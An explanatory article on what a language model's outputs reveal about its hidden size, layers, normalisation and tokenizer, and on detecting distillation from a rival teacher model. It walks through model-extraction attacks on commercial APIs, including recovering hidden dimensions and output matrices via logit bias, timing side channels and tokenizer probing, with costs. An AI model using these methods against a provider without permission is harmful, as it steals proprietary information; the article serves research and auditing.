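# What a model's outputs reveal about its architecture and about distillation from another model

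## What an outside observer can see, and what distillation is

A large language model is a program that continues text. Most people reach one through a company's website or its API (application programming interface), which lets other software send requests. They see prompts and replies but not the weights, training data or internal activations, which *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) describes as hidden. Researchers have developed ways to use the outputs to infer some of what is hidden. Some of these methods concern a model's architecture, which is its internal design and size. Others concern whether its developers used distillation, which means training a model on text that another model wrote. Distillation is a routine way to build a small, cheap model, but companies now also argue over it, because a firm can query a rival's model and train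 a competitor on the answers.

### From prompt to text

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a fixed vocabulary. Meta's first LLaMA models have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and OpenAI's GPT-4 has about 100,000. Given a prompt, a model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the calculation for the next token.

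Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, write a single step as

$$f_\theta(p) = \mathrm{softmax}(W \cdot g_\theta(p))$$

where $p$ is the prompt. Almost the entire network sits inside $g_\theta$, which produces a vector of $h$ numbers; $h$ is the hidden dimension. The matrix $W$ has one row per vocabulary token and converts those $h$ numbers into logits. Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to one. In the LLaMA family $h$ lies between 4,096 and 8,192, far below the number of logits, and this mismatch is what allows an outsider to measure $h$ in some circumstances.

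The architecture is the structure of this calculation, including how many layers $g_\theta$ has, how they connect and how large $h$ is. The weights are the numbers set by training, including $W$, and a large model has billions of them. The training data is the text used to set them. To build a model from scratch, developers choose an architecture, start with random weights and adjust them step by step until the model gives high probability to the training data.

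Providers that disclose probabilities usually report their natural logarithms, or log probabilities. In an example from *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025), a guide for Google's developers, a model must label the sentence "I am not sure if I really like this restaurant a lot". The label "Neutral" gets a log probability of -0.0214 (97.9%), "Positive" gets -4.8219 (0.8%) and "Negative" gets -5.6293 (0.4%). Someone who sees only the reply "Neutral" learns nothing about the other two labels. Settings also make outputs harder to interpret. Temperature, for example, divides the logits before softmax, and OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for its chat API, says that higher values make the output more random. The same weights can therefore produce rather different text on different services.

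### Distillation on probabilities and on text

*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) defines distillation as training a student model with guidance from a teacher. *KDFP* (2026) traces the main versions of distillation to two older works. In 2006 Bucilua and colleagues had a large model generate synthetic data and trained a small classifier on it. In 2015 Hinton and colleagues trained the student to match the teacher's whole output distribution.

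Take the later version first. At each position in a text the teacher gives every token $a$ a probability $q(a)$, the student gives it $\pi(a)$, and training lowers the loss

$$\ell = -\sum_{a} q(a)\,\log \pi(a)$$

The loss is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. In the restaurant example, the student learns that "Neutral" is right and that "Positive" is a little over twice as likely as "Negative". Developers often raise the temperature for both models so that such small differences count for more. At a temperature of 2, with only the three labels allowed, the teacher's probabilities become roughly 87% for "Neutral", 8% for "Positive" and 5% for "Negative".

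When only the teacher's text is available, the student doesn't get that information. The target becomes the single token the teacher produced, with all the probability on it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same kind of loss to show that distillation then becomes ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's text. For the restaurant sentence, the student receives only the word "Neutral". The student can still learn a great deal from text because replies are long. If a developer asks the teacher to solve an equation and it writes a page of working, every token on the page is a training target. *SODA* (2026) describes training on the teacher's text as the dominant approach when the teacher is a proprietary model such as GPT-5 or Claude.

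A competitor generally has to work this way because providers do not release the full distribution. OpenAI's chat API returns log probabilities for no more than the 20 most likely tokens at each position, out of a vocabulary of many thousands. Its stronger GPT-6 models do not return even those. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the request for log probabilities unless reasoning is off, and developers cannot turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which documents an interface for software built for OpenAI's API, lists the log probability field as always empty. Google offered log probabilities for Gemini 2.5 in 2025, but a reply to J_Kvt's *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a thread on Google's developer forum, confirms that the 3.X models no longer return them.

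*A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) partly gets around this limit by sending the same context many times and counting how often each token comes next, which gives an estimate of the model's probabilities. For the restaurant sentence, a thousand requests would return "Negative" about four times. That many requests may be affordable for a few positions, but not for every token of a large training set. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights for download, can read the full distribution directly. So can a company that distils its own large model into a smaller one.

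Other versions of distillation differ in which model writes the text. In on-policy distillation, the student writes and the teacher guides it throughout, including after mistakes the teacher would never have made. This usually requires the teacher's probabilities, though SODA describes an adversarial method that needs only the teacher's text. In that method, a second network learns to score the teacher's replies above the student's, and the student trains to raise its score. Self-distillation may involve no second model. Song and Zheng describe methods in which one copy of the student sees the solution or some feedback and then teaches a copy that has not seen it. The word "distilled" in a model's documentation therefore doesn't by itself show that a rival's text was involved.

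### Four claims that people run together

Someone who says that one model "comes from" another may mean that the two share an architecture, weights, or training data, or that one learned from the other's outputs. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

Models trained separately can have the **same architecture**, and image classifiers are the clearest example. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses a network design called ResNet-18 on both CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, and ImageNet, a much larger collection. Two networks trained separately on those collections share only their design. Among language models, Carlini and colleagues measured a hidden dimension of 4,096 in both Pythia 6.9B and LLaMA 7B, which different organisations trained separately.

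For their CIFAR-10 experiments, Shi and colleagues trained four teachers with different architectures from scratch on the same images, without using any teacher's outputs to train another. They then distilled each teacher into students of all four architectures, so a student's architecture did not indicate which teacher it was distilled from.

**One model learned from the other's outputs.** In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemma-3-4B on answers from GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. The student model kept Gemma's architecture and started from Gemma's weights, and the researchers needed none of OpenAI's training data.

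The claim that two models have **shared weights** is harder to isolate, because copied weights normally bring their architecture with them and carry the effects of the data that the base model (the one from which further training starts) learned from. Shared weights do not imply that either model taught the other. Rawat and colleagues made separate students from one base model, Qwen2.5-3B, using three different teachers, and none of those students learned from another. A copy can also differ in architecture from the original if a developer deletes some of its layers. *Stemma* (2026) tests for shared weights alone, counting two models as related if they are identical or if one derives from the other.

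A model can be built from one company's weights and distilled from another company's model. To make DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the Chinese company DeepSeek took weights from Alibaba's Qwen family and trained them further on text from its own model R1. A test for copied weights should therefore point to Alibaba, and a test for distillation should point to DeepSeek.

### Levels of access

What a tester can check depends on what the model's provider lets them see.

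| Level | What the observer obtains | Where it exists |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Replies to any prompt | Claude through Anthropic's compatibility interface; GPT-6 Astra |
| Probability of the token produced | Also the log probability of each token in the reply, sometimes with the likeliest alternatives | GPT-6.1 Terra with reasoning off; Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Probabilities for supplied text | The probability of each token in a passage of the observer's choosing, whoever wrote it | Open-weight models |
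| Full logits | The raw score of every vocabulary token at every step | Open-weight models; no commercial service known to Carlini and colleagues in 2024 |
| Weights | The model itself, and with it everything above | Open-weight models such as Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS |

The second and third rows differ in which text the log probabilities cover. OpenAI provides them only for tokens its model writes. The method of Rawat and colleagues needs the probabilities a suspect model assigns to a rival's text, so it suits open-weight suspects much better than commercial ones.

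Papers use "black-box" for the access in every row except the last. In *Watermark Basins* (2026), the term means reading only the suspect's text. Carlini and colleagues apply it to models whose APIs returned log probabilities, and Rawat and colleagues say their method needs only black-box access, although it assumes access to logits. Papers also classify access to token probabilities alone in different ways. It is compatible with a strict black box in *Adapting in the Dark* (2026), grey-box in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), and white-box in *DALD* (2024), a paper on recognising machine-written text. "Text-only access" and "probability access" are clearer terms because they specify what the observer has.

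An observer can also have different access to each of the two models being compared. Stemma uses the source model's logits but only the suspect's text. Shi and colleagues need the student's weights but only API access to the teacher. *Leave It to the Experts* (2025) includes a setting where only text is available from both models. A result obtained with one combination of access may not hold for another.

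### p-values, false alarms and lists of candidates

Suppose a tester compares a suspect model's answers to ten prompts with those of four possible teachers, and records which teacher's answer is the closest match on each prompt. One candidate, which the tester chose beforehand, comes first six times. If the ranking were pure luck, that candidate would have a one-in-four chance of coming first on each prompt, and would do so six or more times in about 2% of such tests. This 2% is the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if a stated assumption, the null hypothesis (here, pure luck), is true, not the probability that the suspect was not distilled from that candidate.

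Rawat and colleagues ran a test of this form on 19 student models they had distilled themselves and got p-values between $3.5 \times 10^{-71}$ and $3.9 \times 10^{-121}$. The smaller value is $0.25^{200}$, the p-value when a candidate ranks first on all 200 prompts.

Small p-values like these rule out only chance. A model that was not distilled from any candidate may still resemble one slightly more than the rest, and with enough prompts even a slight resemblance becomes highly statistically significant. Rawat and colleagues found this in a side test for unusual characters that are frequent in text from OpenAI's o1 and o3. Google's gemma-3-12b-it, one of the models they did not expect to be distilled from o1, gave a p-value of $5.0 \times 10^{-11}$. Its score was 0.037, whereas students that had learned from o1 scored at least 0.057, so the effect size separated the two groups even though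 the p-value did not.

A more practical measure is the false positive rate, the share of independent models that the test wrongly flags. Estimating it takes many independent models, which are scarce. *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* (2026) reports a test of watermarks, which are statistical patterns that a developer plants in a model's outputs, with no false detections among ten clean models. At the usual 95% confidence, this result excludes only false positive rates above 25.89%, because at that rate ten clean models would all pass 5% of the time ($(1 - 0.2589)^{10} \approx 0.05$). Lowering the limit to 1% would take 299 clean models with no false detections.

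The same experiments show that a low average false positive rate can hide a high rate for a particular key. The researchers tested 100 secret keys, each of which defines a different watermark, on 30 clean models. Very few of the 3,000 combinations raised a false alarm, but clean models behave so alike that the alarms clustered. One key flagged 18 of the 30 models, so a developer who had happened to pick it would have had a false positive rate of 60%.

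Teacher identification, which picks the most likely teacher from a set of candidates, is a different problem from distillation detection, which decides whether there was a teacher at all. Shi and colleagues favour identification partly because it needs no threshold, since the test simply picks the candidate with the highest score. *Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues, 2025) also assumes a finite set of candidates. But identification always names a teacher, even when the real one is missing from the set or never existed. Detection has to allow the answer "none of these", so someone must decide how large a lead counts as evidence.

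Rawat and colleagues' method identified the teacher of all 19 students but was much less reliable at detection. For detection, they set a threshold on the leading candidate's margin over the runner-up. They tested this rule on cases half of which had the true teacher removed from the candidate set, so guessing would score 50%. The rule was right in 85.5% of cases on the models used to set the threshold, but in only 53.6% when applied unchanged to seven real-world students of DeepSeek-R1. When the researchers left one teacher's students out of the calibration, accuracy was 60.5%, and with the true teacher removed from the set, the rule wrongly identified another candidate as the teacher for 5 of the 19 students. Accuracy on the real-world students rose to 26 of 28 cases when each was judged by a threshold refitted to the other six, but this requires already having several confirmed students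 of the teacher in question.

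## What outputs reveal about a model's architecture

A model's outputs, however many an observer collects, describe a function: for each prompt, they give the probability of each possible next token. An architecture is one way to compute that function, and other architectures can compute it too. Consider a network with a single hidden unit, which takes a number $x$, replaces it with zero if it is negative, and doubles the result. A second network has two hidden units of the same kind and adds them together:

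$$f_1(x) = 2\max(0,x), \qquad f_2(x) = \max(0,x) + \max(0,x)$$

The two networks agree on every input, so no test of their outputs can show whether there is one unit or two. Outputs don't determine the number of layers either. A layer that multiplies its input by 6 gives the same output as a layer that multiplies by 2 followed by one that multiplies by 3. In general, a developer can replace a linear layer $A$ with two linear layers $B$ and $C$ whenever $A = BC$.

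Different weights can also produce identical outputs in large language models. Most of these models are transformers, networks whose layers use a mechanism called attention to let each position in a text draw on earlier positions. Carlini and colleagues proved the result for all the common transformer designs by rotating the model's internal vectors and adjusting the weights on either side to cancel the rotation. They also made GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model with a hidden dimension of 768, look as if its hidden dimension were 1,024. They did this by appending random noise to its hidden vector and adding matching columns to $W$ that were too small to change the predictions much.

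Any inference about architecture therefore assumes that the developer built the model in one of the usual ways and did not disguise it. Under that assumption, outputs reveal quite a lot about the architecture.

### Why logits give away the hidden dimension

Recall that a model's logits are the matrix $W$ times a hidden vector of length $h$. Take a toy model with a vocabulary of four tokens and a hidden dimension of 2, and let the rows of $W$ be (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). Three prompts give these results:

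| Prompt | Hidden vector | Logits |
|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, 0) |
| Second | (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4, 5) |
| Third | (2, 0) | (2, 0, 2, 4) |

The third logit vector equals −0.4 times the first plus 0.8 times the second. Any further prompt would also give a combination of the first two, because a hidden vector $(a, b)$ always produces logits of the form $(a,\ b,\ a+b,\ 2a-b)$, so the logit vectors lie in a plane even though they have four entries. An observer who sees only the right-hand column, without knowing $W$ or the hidden vectors, can count two independent directions and conclude that the hidden dimension is 2.

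For a real model, let $Q$ be the matrix whose columns are the logit vectors from $n$ prompts. Then $Q = WH$, where the columns of $H$ are the hidden vectors, and so

$$\mathrm{rank}(Q) \le h$$

The rank is the number of independent directions. It equals $h$ if the prompts are varied enough for the hidden vectors to span all $h$ dimensions and $W$ does not collapse any of them.

Log probabilities can add one dimension, but never more than one. Converting logits to log probabilities subtracts the same number from every entry of a vector, and that number differs between prompts. In the toy model it is 3.44 for the first prompt, 5.42 for the second and 4.25 for the third. Each subtraction shifts the vector along the direction (1, 1, 1, 1), which does not lie in the plane, so the three vectors of log probabilities are independent and their rank is 3. An observer who has the complete vectors can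 remove the extra dimension by subtracting each vector's average from its entries.

### The measurements of 2024

Carlini and colleagues used the rank argument to estimate $h$. Rounding errors push every logit vector slightly out of its proper space, so the rank of a real $Q$ is as large as the matrix allows. The researchers therefore computed the singular values of $Q$, which measure how far the data extend in each independent direction. These values are large for genuine directions and tiny for those produced by rounding errors, so the researchers estimated $h$ as the position where the ratio between one singular value and the next is greatest.

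With Pythia-1.4B, an open-weight model whose hidden dimension is 2,048, the number of large singular values grew with the number of prompts until it reached 2,048 and then stopped growing. Carlini and colleagues tested six open-weight models, and for five of them the estimate was exact or off by one. For GPT-2 Small, the estimate was 757 rather than the nominal 768, because the method measures the dimension the model effectively uses. The model's hidden vectors vary in only 757 directions at ordinary numerical precision, and although they vary in all 768 at higher precision, about a dozen of those directions are far weaker than the rest.

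Commercial services did not return whole logit vectors, but two of their features together gave the same information. They reported log probabilities for the few likeliest tokens, and they let users add a number, called a logit bias, to the logits of chosen tokens. Suppose that $R$ is the likeliest token and that the observer adds a large bias $B$ to four others. All five now appear in the report. If $y$ stands for the reported log probabilities and $z$ for the original logits, each boosted token $i$ satisfies

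$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B$$

because the number that softmax subtracts is the same for both tokens and cancels. The observer then boosts the next four tokens, and so on. A full vector for a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 25,000 requests, but logits for slightly more than $h$ tokens are enough to measure $h$.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues applied this method to five of its models. They measured hidden dimensions of 1,024 for ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002, for one or two dollars each. Measuring two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost about $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed that all five results were exactly right and asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5 Turbo. For ada and babbage, they also recovered $W$, apart from an unknown $h \times h$ transformation. Outputs alone can't determine this transformation, because models that differ only in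 this way can give identical outputs.

The same data can also show which of two methods a model uses to rescale the hidden vector just before the final multiplication. Most models use either LayerNorm or RMSNorm. LayerNorm first subtracts the vector's mean, which RMSNorm does not do. This confines the vector to $h-1$ dimensions until the model adds a fixed offset. If the observer subtracts the average logit vector from all the others, the offset cancels, and the measured dimension drops by one for LayerNorm but not for RMSNorm. The drop appeared in GPT-2 and Pythia models, which use LayerNorm, but not in LLaMA models, which use RMSNorm. It also appeared in ada and babbage, which suggests that they use LayerNorm.

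Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently found the same leak in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They collected nearly 6,000 output distributions from GPT-3.5 Turbo and found that the singular values drop between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the hidden dimension was 4,096, because corrupted outputs can only add dimensions and because developers usually choose powers of two. The second reason is rather weak, since Babbage-002 has a hidden dimension of 1,536, the LLaMA family includes 5,120 and 6,656, and 4,608, a multiple of 512, lies inside the measured range. Their guess that the model used about 7 billion parameters (individual weights) for each token depends on the hidden dimension being 4,096.

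Finlayson and colleagues also proposed using the space of possible outputs as a signature of the model. In the toy model, every logit vector has the form $(a,\ b,\ a+b,\ 2a-b)$. A second model with the same hidden dimension might produce logits of the form $(a,\ b,\ a-b,\ a+b)$. Only (0, 0, 0, 0) fits both forms, so a single nonzero output shows which of the two models produced it, whatever the prompt. They tested this on Pythia-70M, whose developers published copies saved at many points in training. A logit vector from the copy at step 120,000 fitted that copy's output space but not those of the copies saved just before and after it.

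If a service's logits change but its output space stays the same, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained parts of the model other than the final layer, $W$. A new output space means that $W$ has changed. When two models have the same output space, a shared final layer is by far the most likely explanation. Models with different output spaces may still be related, because a developer who copies a model and lightly fine-tunes its final layer changes the output space. Tests for copied weights therefore have to rely on features that survive such changes.

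Carlini and colleagues reported the leak to the affected providers before publishing, and OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block the measurement or make it more expensive. Logit bias was the feature that mattered most. Even when an API returns no log probabilities, an observer can adjust the biases and watch which token the model returns. Carlini and colleagues recovered logits this way with fewer than four requests per logit. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no method that would recover full outputs once a provider removed logit bias.

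### Measuring under today's restrictions

*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most commercial providers have since withdrawn logit bias and show only the log probability of the token produced. The paper examines what an observer can still measure. Its method, NightVision, needs that log probability for each token, a temperature setting of 2 and timing measurements.

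With logit bias gone, an observer sees a token's log probability only when the model happens to produce that token. The rank argument needs values for the same tokens across many prompts. NightVision gets them by a technique called common-set prompting:

1. The observer searches for prompts that leave the model undecided. Five random characters drawn from scripts such as Arabic, Braille or emoji work well. In one example, the 100 likeliest tokens after such a prompt held 68% of the probability, and only 14% at a temperature of 2.
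2. The observer sends each of 20,000 such prompts up to a million times and records every token with its log probability.
3. The observer discards the prompts and tokens with the most gaps, one at a time, until every remaining prompt has a value for every remaining token. The remaining tokens are the common set, and there must be more than $h$ of them.
4. The observer looks for the point at which the genuine directions give way to noise. The data show no sharp drop as in 2024, only a gradual bend, so the method locates the bend and rounds the result up to a multiple of 128.

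A simplified calculation shows why the second step takes so many requests. Suppose all $V$ tokens are equally likely. After $N$ requests, a given token has appeared for one prompt with probability of about $1 - e^{-N/V}$, and for all $D$ prompts with that probability raised to the power $D$. The expected size of the common set is

$$V\left(1 - e^{-N/V}\right)^{D}$$

If all tokens are equally likely, finding a common set of 4,096 tokens with 100,000 tokens and 20,000 prompts takes about 874,000 requests per prompt, or more than 17 billion in total. Discarding the worst prompts reduces the number, but the unequal token probabilities of real models increase it.

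Ellis and colleagues tested NightVision on 32 open-weight models that they ran themselves, ranging from 135 million to 30 billion parameters. The estimated hidden dimension was off by 23% on average, but it was exactly right for 4 models and within 10% for 12. The average error was 9% for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of their many sub-networks. The worst errors, between 49% and 64%, came from ordinary dense models, possibly because even a million samples per prompt were too few. For Llama-3.1-8B, whose hidden dimension is 4,096, the method searched for the bend between 1,655 and 3,077. When the sample is too small, the result is closer to a lower limit than to an estimate.

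Depth, the number of layers, comes from the clock and not from anything the model writes. When a transformer reads a long prompt of $\ell$ tokens, each of its $L$ layers compares every token with the others, at a cost that grows with the hidden dimension. The delay before the first token of the reply is therefore roughly

$$T \approx \beta\, L\, \ell^2 h + \alpha$$

The observer fits $\alpha$ and $\beta$ on models of known design, measures how long the unknown model takes on prompts of different lengths, and solves for $L$. Because $L$ and $h$ are multiplied together, measuring the hidden dimension 20% too low makes the depth come out 25% too high.

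The parameter count then follows from the other two figures. With the proportions of Llama 3 8B, the formula reduces to about

$$P \approx 2Vh + 13Lh^2$$

For $h = 4{,}096$, $L = 32$ and a vocabulary of 128,256, this gives 8.03 billion parameters, the true size of Llama-3.1-8B. For a model with other proportions, the number 13 is only a guess.

Given an accurate hidden dimension, NightVision's estimates of depth and parameter count were off by about 53% on average for models with at least 3 billion parameters. It might estimate an 8-billion-parameter model at 4 or 12 billion. For smaller models the errors often exceeded 100%, because reading the prompt no longer accounts for most of the delay. Ellis and colleagues also ran the whole method, without supplying the true hidden dimension, on models of between 4 and 30 billion parameters. The average errors were about 40% for the hidden dimension,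 25% for depth and 65% for the parameter count. The depth estimates were better here than in the test that supplied the true hidden dimension, which suggests that these averages depend heavily on which models are tested.

The method is also expensive. Measuring the hidden dimension took between $10^{11}$ and $10^{12}$ tokens per model, 12 to 190 times as many as the 2024 method would have needed. At one dollar per million tokens, the median of $4 \times 10^{11}$ tokens would cost $400,000. The timing stage needs only about 10 million tokens, which would cost about ten dollars.

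Two requirements limit NightVision's use against commercial models. First, its timing stage needs a live service whose delays mostly reflect the model, so it cannot be used on saved replies. Ellis and colleagues sent single requests to a single graphics processor. They could transfer their calibration between two types of processor with errors of around 50%, but they did not test a commercial service, where other users' requests and network delays also affect the time. Second, NightVision's first stage needs log probabilities, which GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 3.X models do not return. The first stage cannot run on those models, and timing alone gives only the product of depth and hidden dimension.

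### Learning from examples, and counting facts

In *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks*, Oh, Augustin and colleagues (2017) learned the connection between outputs and design from examples, without using the rank argument. They trained 10,000 small networks to recognise handwritten digits, varying twelve attributes such as the number of layers, the training algorithm and the share of the data used. They dropped the less accurate networks and added some combinations of the rest. Then they trained another network, a metamodel, to predict the attributes of 5,000 of these classifiers from their answers to 100 images, and tested it on 1,000 other classifiers.

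| What the metamodel receives for each image | Average accuracy over the twelve attributes |
|---|---|
| Nothing (chance) | 34.9% |
| The likeliest digit | 39.5% |
| The least likely digit | 54.4% |
| All ten digits in order of probability | 69.7% |
| All ten probabilities | 73.4% |
| All ten probabilities, on images designed for the test | 80.1% |

Accuracy in the second row, which is the closest to text-only access, is barely above chance. Good classifiers nearly always agree on the most likely digit, so that digit reveals little about how a network works. They differ in how they score the other digits. Using a single image designed for each attribute recovered some of the lost accuracy, reaching 52.7% with only the most likely digit. A language model's reply involves far more choices than a digit does, so these figures do not apply directly to language models.

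Oh and colleagues also sorted 19 larger image classifiers into five architecture families. With 100 images, they picked the right family 90.4% of the time, against 20% by chance. The method works less well on designs missing from its training examples. When those examples had two or three layers of each type and the tested networks had four, the metamodel kept between 77% and 81% of its advantage over chance. Each digit classifier took only about five minutes to train, but training thousands of large language models for the same purpose would be too expensive. The metamodel also learns only which outputs usually accompany a given design, so it could not distinguish the two networks at the start of this section, whose outputs are identical.

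*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates the size of language models from their text alone, by testing how many obscure facts they can recall. A model has to store such facts because it cannot work out the year a particular museum opened the way it can work out a sum. Storing a year between 1500 and 2025 takes about 9 bits. Earlier research estimated that language models can store 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so each such fact occupies between two and five parameters, and a model that recalls more of them must be larger.

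Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. The hardest include questions about the research fields of computer scientists with only 10 to 50 citations. Li compared the scores of 93 open-weight models with their known sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and found that the score rises in proportion to the logarithm of the size. When Li left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the others, the typical error was a factor of 1.48, and 86% of the predictions were within a factor of three. The 90% interval extends about threefold in either direction, so for an estimate of 300 billion parameters it runs from about 100 to 900 billion.

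For mixture-of-experts models, the score on a test of facts tracks the total number of parameters better than the number used for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for instance, has 30.5 billion parameters but uses about 3.4 billion per token, and a size estimate based on its score should be closer to the larger figure.

Recall also depends on training, since a developer who trains longer, or on more obscure text, should get more facts into the same number of parameters. Li partly addresses this objection by comparing 100 open-weight models with known release dates. Newer models of a given size recalled no more than older ones, to within the precision of the data, although their reasoning had improved greatly. Refusals can also lower the estimate. A cautious model may decline to answer questions about people, and Li found that refusals can hide tens of percentage points of a model's score, so the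 estimates for such models are lower limits. The method works on services that return no log probabilities, but it gives only a rough size and does not reveal the shape of the network.

### Transformers and state-space models

An observer might hope to learn at least which broad kind of network a service uses. The main alternative to the transformer is the state-space model. A transformer's attention layers keep a record of every token that grows with the text, while a state-space model updates a state of fixed size after each token. This saves memory, but *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025) explains that it limits how much the model can later retrieve exactly. The limit arises because a state of $b$ bits has only $2^b$ possible values, so it can distinguish at most $2^b$ texts.

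This suggests a simple behavioural test. The tester gives the model a long list of random names and numbers, asks for one of the numbers, and repeats this with longer and longer lists. Accuracy that collapses beyond a certain length would be a sign of a fixed-size state. *Characterizing State Space Model and Hybrid Language Model Performance with Long Context* (2025) reports that pure state-space models do have trouble with precise retrieval compared with models that use attention. But a transformer poorly trained on long texts might fail the same test. Passing it doesn't rule out state-space layers either, because many developers now build hybrids, which combine these layers with a few attention layers that restore much of the retrieval ability. Ordinary benchmarks are no more helpful, since large hybrids such as Jamba and Nemotron match or surpass pure transformers on them, according to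 *CLASP* (2026).

Tasks that require a model to track a changing situation do not distinguish transformers from state-space models. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) notes that both fail at some simple tasks of this sort that older recurrent networks can do. Deliberate attacks may work better. *CLASP* deals with inputs that corrupt the state of a hybrid model, a vulnerability that pure transformers do not share. A text that reliably disrupts one model but not known transformers would be a reason to suspect state-space layers, though a defence such as the one *CLASP* proposes could prevent the disruption.

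The clearest sign of architecture so far has again come from timing. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models mix ordinary attention with layers whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than its square. In the NightVision experiments, the Qwen models fell on a different line from the other models, and Ellis and colleagues had to calibrate them separately.

Probabilities over longer stretches of text mostly show what language models have in common. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, built large tables in which each row is the beginning of a text and each column is a possible continuation. For a wide range of models, a much simpler table of low rank closely approximated the full one. This low rank is a different effect from the one that reveals the hidden dimension, because it emerges in training and is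 absent from an untrained network of the same design. The relations between rows also carry over from one model to another, most likely because both have learned the same language.

### Identifying the tokenizer

Developers usually keep the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, when they build on an existing model, although it is not part of the network. It is easier to recognise from plain text than the number of layers. Most vocabularies contain some tokens that hardly ever occur in the training data, so the model never learns to handle them. If a user asks the model to repeat one, it writes something else. These tokens differ between vocabularies, so a list of failures can point to a particular tokenizer.

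*Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) applied this to closed models from the French company Mistral. Its "medium" model could not repeat strings that typically cause trouble in Meta's Llama 2 models, which agreed with a leak suggesting that Mistral had built the model from Llama 2 70B. Mistral's "large" model failed on strings that typically cause trouble in the company's own smaller models. It also occasionally wrote special markers, including one for tool calls, that later turned out to belong to the tokenizer of another Mistral model.

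With enough requests, an observer can reconstruct a model's vocabulary. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) exploits the limit on how many tokens a model can read, say 1,000. The prompt states a favourite colour, repeats a candidate string 750 times, and then asks for the colour. If the string is a single token, the whole prompt fits and the model answers correctly. If it is two tokens, the repetitions take up 1,500 tokens, so the first sentence is cut off and the model cannot give the answer. Recovering GPT-2 tokens this way takes 819,869,857 requests.

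The token counts on a bill may be a much cheaper clue, because they can help identify the model's tokenizer. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that companies charge by the token, so the tokenizer determines the price of a message. An observer could send a few hundred unusual strings and compare the billed token counts with those from public tokenizers. Like response times, these counts are information about the service, not part of the model's text. Once the tokenizer is known, its vocabulary may reveal something about the developer's data. In *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026) could infer from rare strings whether a given dataset was in the text used to train a tokenizer.

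Even if two models certainly use the same tokenizer, they may not share weights. OpenAI reused GPT-2's tokenizer for GPT-3, and anyone can train a new model from scratch with a published tokenizer. If both models fail on the same rare strings, that is somewhat stronger evidence than a shared vocabulary, because such failures also depend on what the training data left out.

### Why matches are weak evidence

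Developers tend to choose hidden dimensions from a small set of common sizes, and NightVision relies on this when it rounds to multiples of 128. Of the models that Ellis and colleagues list, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B, IBM's Granite 3.0 2B, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo-2-1B and Hugging Face's SmolLM2-1.7B all have a hidden dimension of 2,048, as did OpenAI's babbage. A suspect model with the same dimension could be related to any of them or to none. Models that share a hidden dimension can also differ greatly in size. Qwen3-30B-A3B has the same hidden dimension as Llama-3.2-1B but about 25 times as many parameters.

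An architectural mismatch is stronger evidence than a match, but only against the claim that one model is an unmodified copy of another. Developers can change a model's architecture and keep much of what the model has learned. For example, *Priming* (2026) describes hybrid state-space models made from pretrained transformers, so two models can share an origin but belong to different architectural families.

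Similar behaviour is also a poor guide to architecture, because distillation can transfer it from one architecture to another, as it did with the image classifiers described earlier. Every measurement in this section would identify the Gemma student of GPT-OSS-120B only as a Gemma model. Any trace of the teacher must be in the text the student writes or the probabilities it assigns to words.

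## Wording, sentence patterns and self-identification as traces of a teacher

Each language model has habits of wording that set its text apart. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) sent the same prompts to five chat models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3) and collected 11,000 replies from each. They used 10,000 replies per model to train a neural network classifier to identify which of the five models wrote a given reply. On the remaining replies, it was right 97.1% of the time, against 20% by chance.

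To find out where the signal lies, they altered the replies in various ways and trained a new classifier on each altered set.

| What the classifier reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The original reply | 97.1% |
| The words without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| The formatting alone, with all text blanked out | 73.1% |
| The letters in random order | 39.1% |
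| A paraphrase by another model | 91.4% |
| A translation into Chinese | 91.8% |
| A one-paragraph summary | 58.1% |

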